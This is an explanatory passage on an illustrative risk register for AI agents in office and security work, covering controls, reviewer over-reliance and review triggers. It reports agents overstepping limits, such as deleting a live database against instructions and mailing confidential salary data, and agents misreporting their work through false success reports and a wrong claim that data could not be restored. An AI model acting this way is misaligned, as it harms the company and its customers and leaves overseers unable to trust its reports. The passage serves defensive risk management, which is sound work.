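The entries below are for a fictional company that runs 1,000 hard workflows a month and is considering an automated security operations centre (SOC). The figures are illustrative, and the monetary amounts and thresholds are assumptions.

The first entry covers a wrong change that the agent reports as done.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent updates the wrong customer record and reports success. Staff then send an incorrect invoice. |
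| Cause | Similar customer names, outdated rows, and no check of the saved data |
| Likelihood | High: about 392 undetected errors a month without review. Low confidence, because the inputs come from different tests. |
| Impact | About $200 to correct a typical error, and more if it reaches a customer |
| Controls | A program compares the saved record with the original request. Staff approve changes worth over $10,000. The system keeps earlier versions of each record. |
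| Residual risk | About 39 undetected errors a month if the checks catch 90%. The company has not yet tested this. |
| Owner | Head of sales operations |
| Review trigger | A new model or harness, an error rate above 2% in the monthly sample, or three months |

Errors of this kind become public only if somebody finds them, so a low number of reported incidents isn't good evidence that they are rare. Epoch AI caught a similar failure in its tests, where GPT-6 Astra presented the results of its own faulty setting as an important finding.

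An agent can also complete the requested work and break a company rule along the way.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | The agent sends confidential salary details to a manager who should not have them. |
| Cause | The rule is in a document that the agent did not find, and the agent can email anyone. |
| Likelihood | High until tested. On AutomationBench, the leading model broke a rule in at least 15% of tasks in November. |
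| Impact | Severe for personal data, minor for a notice in the wrong internal channel |
| Controls | The email system blocks recipients who are not on an approved list. The agent receives the relevant rules with each request. A person approves any message that contains personal data. |
| Residual risk | Medium: approved recipients can still receive the wrong information. |
| Owner | Head of human resources |
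| Review trigger | A change in company policy, a new application, any confirmed breach, or three months |

Artificial Analysis found in July that every model it tested broke rules, so changing vendors is unlikely to remove this risk. The likelihood should reflect only violations that would matter to the company.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a coding agent from the software company Replit had deleted a live database despite instructions not to make changes. The agent also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be restored. Only the instructions protected the database, and restricting the agent's access would have blocked the deletion.

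The entry for a missed intrusion depends on whether the agent replaces the company's existing threat hunters or works alongside them.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An attacker enters the network, the automated SOC finds nothing, and the attacker steals customer data over several weeks. |
| Cause | The agent stops searching too early, and no person hunts for attacks. |
| Likelihood | About one missed intrusion a year if the agent replaces staff. Low confidence. |
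| Impact | Severe: stolen data, lost business and the cost of recovery |
| Controls | Conventional detection rules stay switched on. Staff continue to hunt for attacks. The company stages practice attacks and counts how many the agent finds. |
| Residual risk | About one missed intrusion every two years if staff and the agent both hunt |
| Owner | Head of security operations |
| Review trigger | A new model, a missed practice attack, a change in log sources, or three months |

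The public evidence for this entry comes mainly from tests, because people outside a company can't easily tell whether an AI agent was responsible for missing an attack. The likelihood is therefore based on a simple model. Suppose four attackers a year get into the network, and conventional tools detect 70% of them. Of the attackers those tools miss, staff would find half and the agent a fifth.

| Who hunts for attacks | Calculation | Missed intrusions a year |
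|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.60 |
| The agent only | 4 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Staff and the agent | 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.48 |

The agent's one-in-five chance is an assumption, because the Cyber Defense Benchmark's 3.8% is a share of log events rather than attacks. But a low hunting score is still a reason to expect more missed intrusions if the agent replaces people. A weak agent could be useful alongside staff if it catches some attacks they miss and doesn't flood them with false alarms.

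AI also increases the threat from outside, whether or not the company uses any agents itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | An attacker uses an AI agent to find an exposed password and reach the company's data before staff can respond. |
| Cause | Unfixed software flaws, reused passwords and slow response outside working hours |
| Likelihood | High and rising |
| Impact | Severe: stolen or locked data and interrupted services |
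| Controls | Faster software updates, login checks that a stolen password cannot pass, separate networks for critical systems, and round-the-clock response |
| Residual risk | Medium: unknown flaws and deceived staff remain. |
| Owner | Chief information security officer |
| Review trigger | A warning from a national cyber agency, a major new model, a serious flaw in software the company uses, or three months |

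The recent rise in AI-assisted attacks reported by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is real-world evidence for this entry.

A low defensive score gives the company no reason to lower its rating for this risk. The score measures how well one model searches logs, but an attacker can choose a different model and needs different skills. In the risk model above, if AI raised the number of successful break-ins from four to eight a year, a company that relied on the agent alone would miss 1.92 of them instead of 0.96. Weak defence and stronger attackers make each other's effects worse, so Quinn and colleagues' advice to consider combinations of risks applies here.

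### Controls

Narrow permissions limit the damage from an agent's mistakes and from attackers, who could misuse anything the agent can reach. An agent that updates customer records seldom needs to delete them, and one that drafts invoices doesn't need permission to send them. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests treating the breadth of an agent's permissions as part of the attack surface.

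An independent end-state check inspects the saved data rather than the agent's report, as AutomationBench's grader does. For example, a program can check that an invoice matches the contract price or that a deal has the right customer number.

Reversible actions reduce the impact of errors that get through. The company can keep earlier versions of records, hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, or have the agent archive files instead of deleting them. Reversal works only if someone notices the error in time, so it does little for errors that stay hidden for months.

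Staged approval gives an agent more freedom as evidence accumulates. The agent might first propose changes, then make small ones on its own, and later make larger ones. The OCC distinguishes between a person who approves each action beforehand and one who monitors the agent and can step in. Monitoring takes less effort, but it offers little protection when an agent can send a hundred emails before anyone reacts.

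The register should also show how much controls cost. Suppose an error costs $200 to correct, and a reviewer who earns $40 an hour spends five minutes on each completed workflow and catches 90% of errors. For 1,000 hard workflows, review would cost about $3,100 and prevent about $70,000 of losses. For 1,000 simple workflows, it would cost about $3,300 and prevent about $4,700. If each check took ten minutes, reviewing every simple workflow would cost more than it saved, so the company could instead review a random sample and any workflow where a mistake would be expensive.

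When a risk is too large for any of these controls, the company can keep that work away from the agent, which risk managers call avoiding the risk. It can also transfer part of the loss to an insurer or vendor by contract, but not the loss of customers' trust.

### Reviewers who trust the agent too much

The calculation above assumes that reviewers catch 90% of errors, but people tend to rely too heavily on automation that is usually right. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better at monitoring.

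Rare errors are also harder to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner tested this in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) by asking people to look for objects in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Neither experiment involved AI agents, so the exact rates may not apply to office work. But the results suggest that review may become less effective as agents improve. About 42% of the agent's completion reports would be false on hard workflows, and a reviewer would soon learn to be suspicious, but fewer than 3% would be false on simple ones. If reviewers missed 30% of the false reports on simple workflows instead of 10%, about 8 per 1,000 workflows would remain instead of 3.

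The EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. Awareness alone may not be enough, so a company should also measure how well its reviewers catch errors, which it can do by planting known errors in the review queue. If they catch 40 of 50, the company should use a detection rate of 80% in its calculation until it improves the review.

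Reviewers may also notice more mistakes if they have to look up the customer and price before seeing the agent's answer, though this takes more time. A reviewer who just reads "the correct customer has the invoice" and clicks "approve" is mostly checking the agent's prose.

### Review triggers and expiry dates

An organisation should reassess an agent before it goes into use and after any material change. A new model needs reassessment even if its average score is higher, because it may not do better on a particular workflow. Vendors can update a model without changing the product's name, so the contract should require notice of updates. Other material changes include a new harness, wider permissions, a different mix of tasks and a change in company policy.

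Measurements can also trigger a review. Quinn and colleagues recommend key risk indicators, which show when a risk is approaching the limit the organisation has agreed to accept. For the agent that updates customer records, the indicator might be the error rate in a monthly sample of completed work. If the limit is 2%, the owner could investigate at 1.5% and require approval of every change at 2%.

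One objection is that scores change too quickly to be worth recording in a risk register. An entry based on April's best AutomationBench score, for example, would have been badly out of date by November.

Leaderboard scores go out of date, which is a good reason not to copy one into a risk register and leave it there. It is a weaker reason to leave the risk out, because an entry can carry an expiry date and list the model, harness, test version and date behind its estimate. A better model on a leaderboard also doesn't change the agent a company already uses, so the company's estimate for that agent stays useful until the agent, its work or its environment changes.

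The threat from attackers is different, because they can switch to the newest model at once. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 in three months and nearly 6 in a year. An annual review of this entry is therefore too slow, and three months is a more sensible limit between reviews.

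Expiry dates help only if something happens when they pass. Otherwise, a busy owner may renew an entry without reviewing it. When an agent's entry expires, the company can automatically restrict the agent to proposing changes for a person to approve, which gives the owner a reason to run the trial again. The company can't control which models outside attackers use, so an expired entry for that risk should go to a senior manager instead.
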